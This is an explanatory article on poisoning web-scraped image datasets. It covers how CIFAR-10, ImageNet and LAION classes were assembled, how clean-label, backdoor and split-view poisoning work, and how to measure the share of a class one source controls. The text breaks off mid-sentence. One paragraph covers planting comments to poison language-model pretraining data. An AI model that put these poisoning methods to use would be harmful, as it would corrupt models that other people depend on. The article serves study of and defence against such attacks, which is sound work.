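# How much of a web-scraped image class a data poisoner can control

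## How web images become a training class, and where a poisoner enters

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through the examples it learns from. In image recognition, the usual target is a classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "ship" or "truck". Developers give the classifier a large dataset of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels. The training images that share a label form a class. A classifier for ten kinds of object needs ten classes, often with thousands of pictures in each, and the web is the cheapest source of that many pictures.

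Anyone with a website or a photo-sharing account may end up supplying some of the images in a class, and the people who build the dataset will rarely know who supplied them. This gives a poisoner a chance to add images intended to make the finished classifier make a particular mistake.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, imagine a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but it can send its own to people in an organisation whose filter learns from the mail they receive. If it sends junk that borrows the competitor's phrasing, the staff correctly mark it as spam, and the filter learns to treat that phrasing as a sign of spam. The competitor's next genuine newsletter then goes to the junk folder. An altered picture that works the same way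 in an image dataset is called a poison.

### Three ways to collect a class

The simplest way to collect images for a class is a live image search. The builder enters the class name into a search engine, saves the top results, and uses the query as their label, so images returned for "frog" go into the frog class. An attacker's altered pictures must be online before the search, and the engine must rank them high enough for the builder to keep them. The attacker usually doesn't know when the search will happen or who will run it.

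Other builders publish a list of web addresses, each paired with a label or caption, and leave users to download the pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call these distributed datasets, and give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the reasons for leaving the pictures out. LAION-5B, the best-known list, has five billion entries. Older lists of faces, such as PubFig and FaceScrub, pair each address with one person's name, so each person is a class. An attacker can read the list to see which addresses matter. Anyone who controls one of those addresses, for example by buying a lapsed domain name, can swap the picture after the maintainers have made the list and before a user downloads it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The attacker cannot change the labels or choose the addresses, because the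 list sets both.

On the third route, the dataset's builders download candidate images, have people remove the wrong ones, and store the rest. Users get copies of the stored files, so changing the original web page after collection doesn't affect what they receive. A poisoned image has to be online when the builders collect candidates, and it has to look to the reviewers like it belongs in the class.

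Real datasets mix these routes. For example, the ImageNet project says on its website that its dataset is a list of web images for each concept and that it doesn't own the images' copyright. It also gives researchers access to the images under certain terms.

### Two datasets that began as search results

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet turn up constantly in research on poisoning, and the builders of both started from search engines.

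The pictures in CIFAR-10 come from an earlier collection, Tiny Images. To build it, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, searched for each non-abstract noun in WordNet, a lexical database of English, on seven image search engines, including Google, Altavista and Flickr. Over eight months they downloaded about 97 million pictures, with a limit of 3,000 per word. After they removed blank images and duplicates within each word, 79,302,017 remained, spread over 75,062 words and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Each picture's label was the word used to search for it, and it was often wrong. Torralba and colleagues checked 3,526 pictures by hand, drawn from the first 250 results for each word. Accuracy dropped after the hundredth result and then settled at about 44%.

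CIFAR-10 is a cleaned subset of this, with 60,000 pictures in ten classes. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 of them are for training, 5,000 per class. Paid students checked the pictures under each class name and rejected those that did not fit. Because 3,000 pictures per word were too few to fill a class, they also looked under narrower words, such as "cargo ship" and "ocean liner" for the class "ship". A CIFAR-10 class therefore contains results from several search terms as well as several search engines.

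To build *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) ran many search queries for each concept, because search engines at the time returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query. They used every WordNet synonym for the concept, added words from its parent concept ("whippet" also became "whippet dog"), and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate pictures per concept on average. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the concept's definition beside a set of candidates and voted on which ones showed it. A picture was included only if a convincing majority voted for it.

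*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search query had already fixed each image's label, and workers only confirmed or rejected it. They rejected many images. Deng and colleagues put the average accuracy of web image search at around 10%. The Tiny Images figure was much higher, at 44%, perhaps in part because its hand check stopped at the first 250 results. An independent check found that 99.7% of the images that passed the workers' vote were correct. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use comes from an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives its size as 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 in each class.

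The two histories have much the same consequences for a poisoner. The search term determines which class a picture can enter, and human checkers remove pictures of the wrong object, but nobody asked them to look for tampering. A photograph of a frog with a faint, carefully computed disturbance in its pixels is still a photograph of a frog, so a precision of 99.7% is no evidence that a class is free of such images.

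### Kinds of poisoning attack

The crudest attack changes labels. An attacker who controls both the pictures and their labels can teach the model that one dog is a cat by adding several copies of the dog's picture to the training set under "cat". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this label flipping in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It fails where somebody else assigns or checks the labels. A clean-label attack avoids this problem because its poisoned examples look correctly labelled to a person. NIST considers the clean-label setting more realistic, and notes that such attacks typically need more poisoned examples.

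How far an attacker is confined to clean labels depends on whether the collection process includes a human check, which forces poisoned images to match their labels. Without that check, an attacker can in effect relabel a photograph of a truck as "frog" by getting it to rank in searches for that word, or by substituting it for the image at a URL listed under "frog".

Attacks also differ in what triggers the mistake. In a backdoor attack, the model errs whenever an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021) gives the example of a vision system that fails to identify anyone whose shirt carries a certain symbol. The attacker must tamper with the training data and later present the trigger. A triggerless attack makes the model misclassify one chosen image, which the attacker does not need to alter.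 Either kind of attack can be clean-label.

*Poison Frogs* describes a triggerless, clean-label method whose steps show why an attacker using this kind of method usually poisons only one class. For example, an attacker might want the model to classify one particular photograph of an airplane as a frog.

1. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a frog and adjusts its pixels with two aims at once. The result must stay close to the original frog photograph, and it must also land as close as possible to the airplane photograph in the network's internal representation, the numbers from which the last layer picks a label.
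2. A person who checks the poison sees a frog, so it enters the training set under "frog".
3. In the simplest case, where developers retrain only the last layer of an existing network, training moves the boundary between the classes so that the poison falls on the frog side. The airplane photograph lies right beside it and goes along.

When developers retrain the whole network, a single poison no longer works, because the network learns to tell the poison from the airplane. In this case, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisons, each made from a different frog photograph with a faint overlay of the airplane.

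All 50 poisons are frog images because poisons must come from the class whose label the attacker wants the model to give the chosen picture. A doctored picture of a truck would enter the dataset under "truck" and teach the network to call the airplane a truck. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the same restriction for the backdoor attacks they test, in which the attacker alters images from a single class. Papers call this the base class, or sometimes the target class, but the image under attack is also called the target, so "poisoned class" is clearer. An attacker who only wants to make the model worse at everything could spread poisons across all the classes, but NIST points out that ordinary performance tests reveal a general loss of accuracy.

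### The assumption that poisons will be scraped

Shafahi and colleagues reason that an attacker who needs no control over labels can get poisoned images into a dataset by leaving them on the web for a data collection bot to scrape. They did not test that step, since their experiments put the images straight into the training set. It is fair to assume the step is possible, because builders who take pictures from strangers may well take a doctored one, but this does not establish how many they will take.

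Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured the corresponding step for text in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They consider an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages in the hope that a language model will learn from them. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, 71.9% of the comments they planted survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to clean training data. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

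Much of that loss comes from pages with nowhere to comment. For a comment that does get onto a page, the chance of reaching the training data is 0.719 × 0.055, or roughly 4%. Graf and colleagues also found that text in automated advertisements does not reach the training data, because the crawler's plain text leaves it out. These figures do not apply to images, which have to get past search rankings and sometimes human voters. Still, a poison that an attacker has posted can have only a small chance of reaching a dataset.

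Most papers on data poisoning do not examine how an attacker would get access to the training data. Carlini and colleagues describe a vast literature that assumes this access and then studies the resulting damage. In 2023 they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, and they suggested that this neglect was one reason. Papers normally give the attacker's budget, meaning how much data the attacker can poison, as a percentage of the training data. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) still does so, with a budget of 0.05% in its tests on TinyImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet.

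Occasionally a paper justifies the percentage of the data it assumes an attacker controls. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), on models that predict quantities, assumes a significant fraction because such data often come from sensors and industrial equipment. Only a few suppliers make these devices, so many devices share the same weakness, and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise the others at negligible extra cost. This is the right kind of argument because it is based on where the data come from. A similar argument for web images would have to show that a few parties supply much of a class.

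In an appendix, Schwarzschild and colleagues examined how large a percentage of a class one party could control. They tallied the sources of Google Images results for the ten CIFAR-10 class names.

### Three measures of a poisoning budget

The percentage of images a poisoner controls depends on whether it is measured against one class or the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has 10 classes of 100 images each, and an attacker alters 10 of the dog images. The poison count is 10. The class share, the number of poisons divided by the number of images in the poisoned class, is 10%. The dataset share, the number of poisons divided by the number of images in the whole dataset, is 1%.

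A paper that grants a clean-label attacker "1% of the training data" here has granted a tenth of all the dog pictures, which is a good deal harder to get hold of than it sounds. Even someone who controlled every dog picture would have a dataset share of only 10%. (If the attacker adds 10 new pictures and leaves the old ones alone, the class grows to 110 images and the class share is about 9.1%. With so few poisons the difference hardly matters.)

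The number of poisoned images also needs to be stated. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share of the dataset at 1% while they enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000, and the fraction of trials in which the attack worked rose for some attacks and fell for others. But class share is the first figure to consider when judging whether an attacker could get the poisons in at all, because a website or photo account supplies images to particular classes and can poison only the images it supplies.

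## Counting the sources behind a class

Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the first 100 Google Images results for each CIFAR-10 label and counted how many images came from each of the five most common sources. The analysis takes up one paragraph and one table in an appendix.

Their counts fill the first five columns of numbers below. The last two columns add some arithmetic, which the next few paragraphs explain.

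| Search term | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Top five together | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 23 | 29–52 |
| automobile | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 31 | 24–36 |
| bird | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 23–51 |
| cat | 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 21–39 |
| deer | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 25 | 23–49 |
| dog | 14 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 36 | 19–25 |
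| frog | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 20 | 31–62 |
| horse | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 24 | 27–46 |
| ship | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 22–39 |
| truck | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 30 | 21–38 |

Because each search covers 100 results, the image counts are also percentages. The largest source supplied between 5% (frog) and 14% (dog) of the results, and 8.3% on average. The top five sources together supplied between 20% (frog) and 36% (dog), and 27.1% on average. On average, nearly three quarters of a label's images therefore came from smaller sources not listed in the table.

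### Three measures of concentration

The top-1 share is the fraction of a class's images that come from its largest source. It is the most useful figure for judging a poisoning budget because it is the largest fraction of the class that an attacker who controls one source can alter. The top-5 share is the same limit for an attacker who controls the five largest sources.

Neither figure describes the other sources. Two classes can have the same top-1 share while one draws the rest of its pictures from ten sites and the other from ninety. The effective number of sources takes all of them into account. It is one divided by the sum of the squared source shares:

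effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Ten sources with 10% each give 1 / (10 × 0.01) = 10. If one source has 50% and fifty others have 1% each, the result is 1 / (0.25 + 0.005), or about 3.9, so this class of 51 sources is about as concentrated as one with four equal sources.

The table lists only the five largest sources for each label, so we can only bound the effective number. For "dog", the listed sources have shares of 0.14, 0.09, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03, and the squares of these shares add up to 0.0338. The other 64 images came from unlisted sources, each of which supplied at most three, since the fifth-largest source supplied three.

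- At one extreme, 64 different sources supplied one image each. They add 64 × 0.0001 = 0.0064 to the sum, which becomes 0.0402, and the effective number is 24.9.
- At the other extreme, 21 sources supplied three images each and one more supplied the last image. They add 0.0190, the sum becomes 0.0528, and the effective number is 18.9.

For "frog", the squared shares of the listed sources add up to only 0.0082, and 80 images remain unlisted. If each of those images came from a different source, the effective number of sources is 61.7. If each source supplied three images, except one that supplied two, the effective number is 31.3. The range is wide because the table leaves out so much of the class.

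The effective number shouldn't be used in place of the top-1 share. Dog's largest source had 14% of the class, whereas an even split among its 19 to 25 effective sources would give each only 4% or 5%. The effective number is more informative about an attacker who wants to gain a large share by taking over many sources, which will be slower for frog than for dog.

### Is a tenth of a class a large budget?

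Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that sources are generally not very dominant and that each supplies few images. They use this conclusion to set how many images an attacker may poison in their benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing attacks. In one CIFAR-10 test, a model pretrained on other images trains further on 250 images per class, and the attacker may poison 25 images in all. They consider 25 out of 250 a large number for realistic settings, and add that using fewer poisons lets researchers with modest computers run the tests. When the model trains from scratch on all of CIFAR-10, they allow 500 poisons and refer the reader to the Google Images count. This is also 10% of a class, which has 5,000 images, if all the poisons belong to one class.

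For nine of the ten labels, no single source reached 10% of the results, which supports the benchmark's limit of 25 images in a class of 250. For dog, one source supplied 14%, which would come to 35 images in a class of that size, ten more than the benchmark allows.

The other classes also need only a few sources to pass 10%. The two largest together are enough for airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, horse, ship and truck, and frog needs three. An attacker would have to control those particular sources, which may be hard, but these counts don't rule out control of a tenth of a class. Calling a 10% class share "large" seems fair, but it is not a maximum.

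(The appendix also argues that even a tenth of one class is a tiny part of a dataset with 1,000 classes, but that is a point about dataset share.)

### Below the hundredth result

The classes in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are many times larger than 100 images, and the count gives no evidence of where the other images come from.

Suppose a builder fills a dog class with the first 1,000 results for "dog", and the leading source supplies 14 of the first 100. If it supplies none of the other 900, its share of the class is 1.4%, and if it supplies all of them, its share is 91.4%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the count from the first 100 isn't enough to determine where the share falls between them. It could be below 14%, because deeper results may come from many small sites with one dog picture each. It could also be above 14%, because a stock photo library can keep supplying dog pictures after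 small sites run out.

The first 100 results are the ones Google ranked highest, so they are not a random sample of the class, and a margin of error that assumes random sampling would be meaningless.

In practice, few dataset builders go 1,000 results deep on one query. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet each combine results from several related search terms, and the more recent EntityNet was built in much the same way. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (Ging, Walter and colleagues, 2025) describes how its 33 million captioned images were gathered with 416,000 search queries, or about 79 images per query. If a class consists of many shallow searches, counting the first 100 results is about the right depth for each search, and the main question is how the searches combine.

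A source's share of the pooled class is the average of its shares in the separate queries, weighted by how many images each query contributes. For example, a site with 14% of the results for "dog" and 2% of those for "whippet" has 8% of a class that takes equal numbers from both. The top-1 share of the pooled class therefore cannot exceed the weighted average of the top-1 shares in the separate queries, and it equals that average only if the same source comes first in every query.

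*Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) examined news searches in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States. It found little concentration within a typical query but a great deal once the queries were pooled, with 2.1% of outlets accounting for half of all results. The pooled finding concerns inequality between outlets, which the study measures with the Gini coefficient. This is 0 when all sources are the same size and approaches 1 when a few have nearly everything. Adding hundreds of outlets that appear only once raises the coefficient even if no outlet's share has grown, so it is a poor guide to a poisoning budget. The finding does show that the same outlets recur across queries, so a count should cover both the separate queries and the pool.

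Cleaning changes the shares too. The count covers raw search results, but a finished class contains only the images that pass the builder's checks. If the checkers keep all 14 images from the dog class's largest source and half of the other 86, that source's share rises from 14% to about 25% (14 of 57). Sources of clear, correctly labelled photographs are the most likely to gain share this way, and an attacker would presumably take care to run one.

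Schwarzschild and colleagues do not define "source". It could mean the website that shows the picture or the server that stores the file, and under either definition a photo-sharing platform with thousands of separate users could count as one source. Their appendix also doesn't give the date, location or language of the searches, so no one can repeat them exactly.

### Rare and commercial names

The ten labels are all common nouns, and pictures of cats and trucks are plentiful. Many datasets have narrower classes. In *Google Images Search Results as a Resource in the Anatomy Laboratory*, Wink, Telfer and Pascoe (2022) searched for 39 anatomical terms in January and May 2020 and recorded the websites behind the first ten results for each. For "inferior epigastric vessels", five of the ten pictures came from a single book chapter.

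With only ten results, each picture is 10% of the total, so the 50% here is not directly comparable with dog's 14%. Still, a high share might be expected when few pages show a thing, because one page with several good pictures can then dominate the results.

When good pictures are scarce, the builder of a class may also look for other sources. The team behind *THINGS*, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, began with 30 candidate pictures per object from each of Google Images, Bing Images and the photo-sharing site Flickr. For most objects this gave too few good pictures, so the team searched the web by hand, including the auction site eBay. A class built this way could be more varied than a page of search results, or it could come mostly from one or two platforms. Ging and colleagues likewise found that image search engines often return poor results for rare things, and they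 added descriptive words such as colours only to queries for popular ones.

Commercial names have a different problem, which is that a count by website could make the class look more varied than it is. Search Engine Land's *The Getty-Shutterstock merger*, a trade-press article, describes a stock photo market in which a handful of companies dominate search results, several of them through more than one website. It says that platforms like Freepik create thousands of AI-made variations on popular subjects such as "cute dog photos". Many of the free pictures are also available on dozens of competing sites. The article was written by a search consultant who used to work for Shutterstock. It does not give each source's share, so it is only a reason to count again.

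According to the same article, small stock libraries grew explosively after Google changed its ranking in 2019 to favour a wider range of sites. If that is right, one search company can change the sources' shares in every class at once, and counts like the one above will go out of date even if the pictures on the web stay the same.

### Later measurements

No later study appears to have repeated the count for the CIFAR-10 labels or for another list of everyday objects. In the closest study, *From authority to similarity* (2026), Pearce, Borie and colleagues searched in June 2022 for "climate change" and "biodiversity loss" in Australia, Brazil, China, Mexico, the Netherlands and Nigeria, translating the terms where necessary. Their source counts add up to 60 results per topic, consistent with taking the first ten from each country. They list every website that appeared more than once and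 give the total number of websites, so the effective number can be calculated exactly.

Wink and colleagues list the ten most frequent of their 130 websites, led by Wikipedia with 62 of the 390 images. This is enough to determine the effective number to within two. The table below compares these results with the two extremes of the CIFAR-10 count.

| Search | Results counted | Top-1 share | Top-5 share | Effective number of sources |
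|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 14% | 36% | 19–25 |
| Frog | 100 | 5% | 20% | 31–62 |
| 39 anatomical terms, pooled | 390 | 16% | 36% | 22–23 |
| Climate change, six countries pooled | 60 | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| Biodiversity loss, six countries pooled | 60 | 5% | 18% | 45 |

The largest source's share was between 5% and 16% in every search, which is closer agreement than one might expect from such different searches. This only loosely supports the original count, though, because encyclopedias and public bodies publish a lot of pictures of anatomy and climate change, and hardly anyone would train an object classifier on those subjects.

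Pearce and colleagues also counted the sources of text results for the same topics and found them more concentrated than the image sources. For "climate change", the effective number of sources works out at 9 for text and about 30 for images, and for "biodiversity loss" it is 30 for text and 45 for images. They argue that Google ranks web pages largely by the authority of the site, but ranks images largely by how much they resemble other images for the same query. A poisoner's unknown site is therefore more likely to appear among image results than text results, but less likely to supply many of them.

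Images collected from many websites can still include many duplicates. The 60 climate change results, the top ten from each of six countries, came from 46 websites, but five images filled 29 of the 60 places. Removing duplicates would leave far fewer pictures and could considerably change each source's share of the set.

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 did not count the sources behind an image class. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) collected about 5.4 million image results before the 2023 Swiss elections, but it sorted only its text results by source and sorted the images by what they showed. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a collection for testing detectors of AI-made images, lists the five websites that supplied the most pictures to each of its two classes. The fact-checking site leadstories.com supplied the most AI-made images, with 131, and the next site supplied 49. Every dataset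 builder could publish a list like this, but this one reflects a targeted collection from news and fact-checking sites, so it is weak evidence about image search in general.

Better recent evidence on how much the choice of search engine matters also comes from text. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) examined the websites cited in the two companies' AI-written search summaries. For Chinese queries, the most common website accounted for 27.1% of the citations on Baidu and 6.6% on Google. Yagci, Sünkler and colleagues compared the top ten text results for 3,537 queries in *A Comparison of Source Distribution and Result Overlap in Web Search Engines* (2022) and found that Google and Bing always shared less than 32% of them. The CIFAR-10 count used Google alone, so a builder who relies on another engine should assume that the largest source and its share will be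 different.

### Repeating the count

The existing numbers are old and narrow in scope, so anyone who needs a figure for a particular dataset would do better to make a new count. Counting the sources for a handful of classes is not much work.

1. *Choose the queries.* Use the ones that the dataset's builder used or would use, including synonyms, narrower terms and translations. Note how many images each query contributes to the class.

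2. *Choose the depth.* Go as far down the results as the builder does. If this is impossible, report the depth reached and make no claim about the rest.

3. *Fix the conditions.* Write down the search engine, date, country and language. *Invisible in Search?* (2025), an audit of Google's pictures of Holocaust victims from 35 locations, is a good model. Its researchers used a virtual private network to appear in each country, checked before every search that their internet address matched, and cleared the browser after every query so that earlier searches could not influence later ones.

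4. *Repeat each search.* Results vary even under identical conditions, as *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (2021) warns. *Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents* (2021) dealt with this by having several automated browsers run each query and averaging the number of distinct websites they found.

5. *Record two addresses for every result.* One is the page that displays the picture and the other is the location of the image file. A blog may show a photograph that a different company stores, and whoever controls the stored file can replace it without touching the blog.

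6. *Remove duplicates and rejects as the builder would.* The rule for duplicates decides who gets the credit. Ging and colleagues kept the largest copy of each picture, so under their rule an image that appears on five sites belongs to the one with the biggest file. Keep the list of discarded copies, because it shows which sites share pictures.

7. *Calculate the three measures.* Give the top-1 share, top-5 share and effective number for each query and for the pooled class, and say whether "source" means a website, a hosting platform, an account or an owner.

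Automating the third and fourth steps is getting harder. Google's *Custom Search JSON API*, the official tool for running searches from a program, no longer accepts new customers and closes on 1 January 2027. Ging and colleagues report that it returned at most 100 images per query and that its results differed considerably from those on the ordinary Google Images page. A count made with a search tool may therefore not apply to a class that a person assembled in a browser.

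Publishing the image count for every source, instead of stopping at the fifth, would also be useful. Without the missing counts, the effective number for frog could be anything from 31 to 62. A full list would let readers merge entries they believe belong to the same party and recalculate the shares.

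## Deciding what counts as one source

Merging entries in a source count requires a rule for which ones belong together, and the choice of rule can greatly change the answer. For the class "dog", the largest source supplied 14 of the first 100 Google Images results. One person could have altered all 14 pictures if that source was a breeder's website, but if it was a photo-sharing platform, 14 strangers may have posted one picture each.

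For a poisoning budget, a source should be whatever one party could alter alone. That could be a web domain, a hosting platform, an uploading account or everything one owner runs. Most published counts use the domain, because every image URL contains one.

### Web domains

A domain is a name that someone registers, such as example.com. Its holder decides which server handles requests for every address under that name, so they can replace any picture there. If a blogger has one domain and stores the pictures on it, counting by domain correctly treats the blogger as one source.

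Software often counts host names instead, and one domain can have many. Pinterest, for example, delivers pictures from i.pinimg.com and i-h1.pinimg.com, among others. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) trim both to pinimg.com, so that Pinterest counts once.

A program that trims every host name to its last two parts would count all British sites ending in .co.uk as a single source. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset built from web pages, avoids this by using the Public Suffix List, which records the endings under which separate parties can register names. This reduced its 10,295 host names to 8,155 domains. The list also includes some hosting services, such as github.io, so that each customer counts separately, but some programs ignore those entries. Anyone publishing a count should say which rule they used.

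### Hosting platforms and content networks

An online shop may store its product photos with Shopify, which supplies the shop's software. A busy site may use a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of files around the world so that pages load faster. Customers can alter only their own files, but the hosting company can alter every file it stores, and so can a hacker or employee with enough access.

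Lee and colleagues studied CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned image addresses released with *DataComp* (2023). Among the English-captioned images from its 50 largest domains, 27.1% came from content delivery networks and 18.6% from website hosting services. For nearly half of these images, the domain identifies the company that stores the file but may not show whose website displays it. CommonPool doesn't record the page where each image appeared, so nobody can work this out from the list alone. Lee and colleagues recommend that future datasets record the page.

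When a company stores files for its customers, counting by domain overstates what any one customer controls. It can also understate what the company controls, because some customers serve those files under their own domain names.

Trimming host names makes the first error worse. In one sample of CommonPool, the 50 largest domains covered 96,436 host names, or about 1,900 each. Some of these will be extra servers, like Pinterest's, which should count as one source. Many others presumably belong to individual customers, such as separate blogs on one blogging service, and trimming merges these unrelated sites into one source.

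### Uploading accounts

Someone with an account on an image platform can add pictures and usually delete them, but can't change or delete anyone else's. Counting each domain as one source therefore overstates how many images an account holder can control. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) describes a collection of 99,206,564 images, all from Flickr. Counting by domain gives one source for the whole collection, while counting by account gives 578,268 sources with an average of about 172 images each. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024) reports roughly 360,000 contributors and 6 million pictures for the stock photo site Unsplash, or about 17 pictures per contributor.

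*Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the open web, but it took images from two platforms with a great many contributors: 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons and 3.2 million from iNaturalist, a site where people post photographs of wildlife.

Some users have far more photographs than average. *The Strength of Weak Cooperation* (2008), a study of Flickr's early years, found that 20% of users owned more than 82% of the photographs. Counting by account also understates the reach of someone with accounts on three platforms.

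Before the builder collects the pictures, an account holder can upload as many poisons as the platform allows. After someone publishes a list of addresses, split-view poisoning requires putting a new picture at a listed address. If the platform gives every upload a new address, the account holder can only delete pictures, and only the platform can swap them.

### Owners

When one company runs several domains, counting by domain understates how many images it controls. Automattic, for example, runs both wordpress.com and wp.com, and SmugMug has owned Flickr since 2018. Someone with company-wide authority could alter pictures on all of that company's sites.

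Similar domain names are a poor guide to ownership. The two largest sources of photographs in *WildAIGC-Bench* are www.abc.net.au, with 201 images, and abcnews.com, with 177. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation runs the first and an unrelated American network runs the second, so counting them as one source would be a mistake.

Copyright is also a poor guide to what counts as one source. A photographer who sells one picture through a dozen stock sites may own the rights to every copy but be unable to change any of the files. Lee and colleagues find copyright too hard to trace online, so they treat whoever put a picture on a web page as its owner. They separately list whoever controls the image's address as its host. The host matters more for poisoning after collection.

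Registration records often hide a domain's owner, so a count by owner will usually treat some domains with the same owner as separate sources. This can make the class look less concentrated than it is, because merging two sources can raise the largest share but never lower it.

### One class counted three ways

Suppose a class has 100 photographs of dogs:

- 30 come from a photo-sharing platform, where one user posted 8 and 22 others posted one each.
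- 36 come from six online shops, with 6 each. The shops have separate domains, but one pet food company owns them all.
- 34 come from 34 unconnected websites, with one each.

The table treats each shop or website as a single account, since one login may be enough to change its pictures.

| Unit counted | Number of sources | Largest source | Largest share | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
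| Account | 63 | One platform user | 8% | 29.8 |
| Domain | 41 | The platform | 30% | 8.7 |
| Owner | 36 | The pet food company | 36% | 4.5 |

Each of the three counts is correct for a different attacker. Someone who steals the busiest user's password can reach 8 pictures. Someone who breaks into the platform's servers can reach 30, and a dishonest manager with access to all six shops can reach 36. If a paper assumes that the attacker controls 10% of this class, that is more than an ordinary user could reach but well below what the company could.

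Counting each account as one source seems the best default for pictures on platforms, because ordinary users greatly outnumber people who control a whole platform. For sites that store their own pictures, counting by domain is good enough. The owner's share is also worth reporting as a worse case.

### Domain counts for large datasets

The best-known domain counts are for the lists published by LAION, and they are several years old. Willison (2022), in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, describes a database that he and Andy Baio made from 12 million images in LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-5B that a program selected for visual appeal. About 47% of the images came from 100 domains. Pinterest's image host supplied more than a million, or roughly 8.5%.

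Which source ranks second also depends on how images are grouped. Fine Art America, which sells prints, has 601,106 images under its largest host name and about 698,000 under its whole domain, making it the second-largest domain. But wp.com and wordpress.com, both owned by Automattic, have about 819,000 between them, so Automattic would rank second in a count by owner.

Buschek and Thorp counted nearly 155 million image-caption pairs from Pinterest in all of LAION-5B, or about one in forty, in *Models All The Way Down*, an investigation for the research project Knowing Machines. Another 140 million came from Shopify and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations. These sites host many pictures, and many of those pictures have captions. LAION kept only images with alt text, a description in a page's code that screen readers can read aloud, and fewer than 40% of images on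 the web have it. SlidePlayer seems to add this text automatically, while Shopify's sellers write it to rank higher in searches.

Beyond these very large sources are millions of small domains. LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller list, draws on 5.6 million domains, averaging about 70 images each. *OmniCorpus* (2024), a collection of web pages with their pictures, has images from 14 million domains. Domains supplied a mean of 615 images but a median of only 6, and Blogspot and WordPress together supplied over 10% of the total.

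In *Multimodal C4* (2023), a similar collection, the largest tenth of domains hosts 89% of the images but only 77% of the pages. Shared image hosts probably explain much of the difference. But that tenth includes hundreds of thousands of domains, so the 89% figure doesn't help estimate what share of the images one attacker could control.

In the most recent count, Lee and colleagues found that the 50 largest domains in CommonPool hold about 45% of its English-captioned images. The 100 largest domains in the LAION-Aesthetics sample held only a slightly larger share. When Lee and colleagues used a sample ten times larger, only one of the 50 domains changed. A few million images therefore seem enough to identify a dataset's largest domains, although rare classes would need more.

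A single file can also appear many times in a dataset. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found one address 27,162 times in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The address leads to a blank white picture on a website for computer drivers. Whoever controls that file controls all 27,162 entries, unless the dataset's builder removes duplicates.

### Why a class can differ from its dataset

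These figures don't give any source's share of a particular class. Shopify supplied 2.4% of LAION-5B, but Elazar and colleagues found that one of its host names supplied almost 6% of the English part. The same host name supplied only 2% of the LAION-Aesthetics sample, which comes from that English part. Pinterest's share rose from about 2.6% of LAION-5B to 8.5% of the sample. Selecting by language and appearance was enough to change the shares severalfold, and a class such as "frog" is a much narrower selection.

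A site's share of a dataset is a weighted average of its shares of the classes, just as its share of a class is a weighted average of its shares of the search queries. If a dataset has 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, a site that supplies 1,000 images has 0.1% of the dataset, whether it supplies one image to every class, which is 0.1% of each, or the entire frog class.

The top-1 share of the dataset cannot exceed the weighted average of the top-1 shares of its classes, as with pooled queries. Because different sources lead different classes, classes are usually more concentrated on average than the dataset by this measure, although any single class may be less concentrated.

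### Counting within one class

With a labelled dataset, each source's share of a class is easy to calculate by counting the class's images from that source and dividing by the size of the class.

A captioned dataset has no classes, so researchers have to construct them. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) did this for all 1,000 ImageNet categories by retrieving images whose captions closely matched a description of the category. The retrieved images looked very unlike ImageNet's, so the number of sources in a class built from captions shouldn't be used as the number for the ImageNet class with the same name.

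A simpler method is to search the captions for the class name. Willison's public search page has closed, but his steps are easy to adapt:

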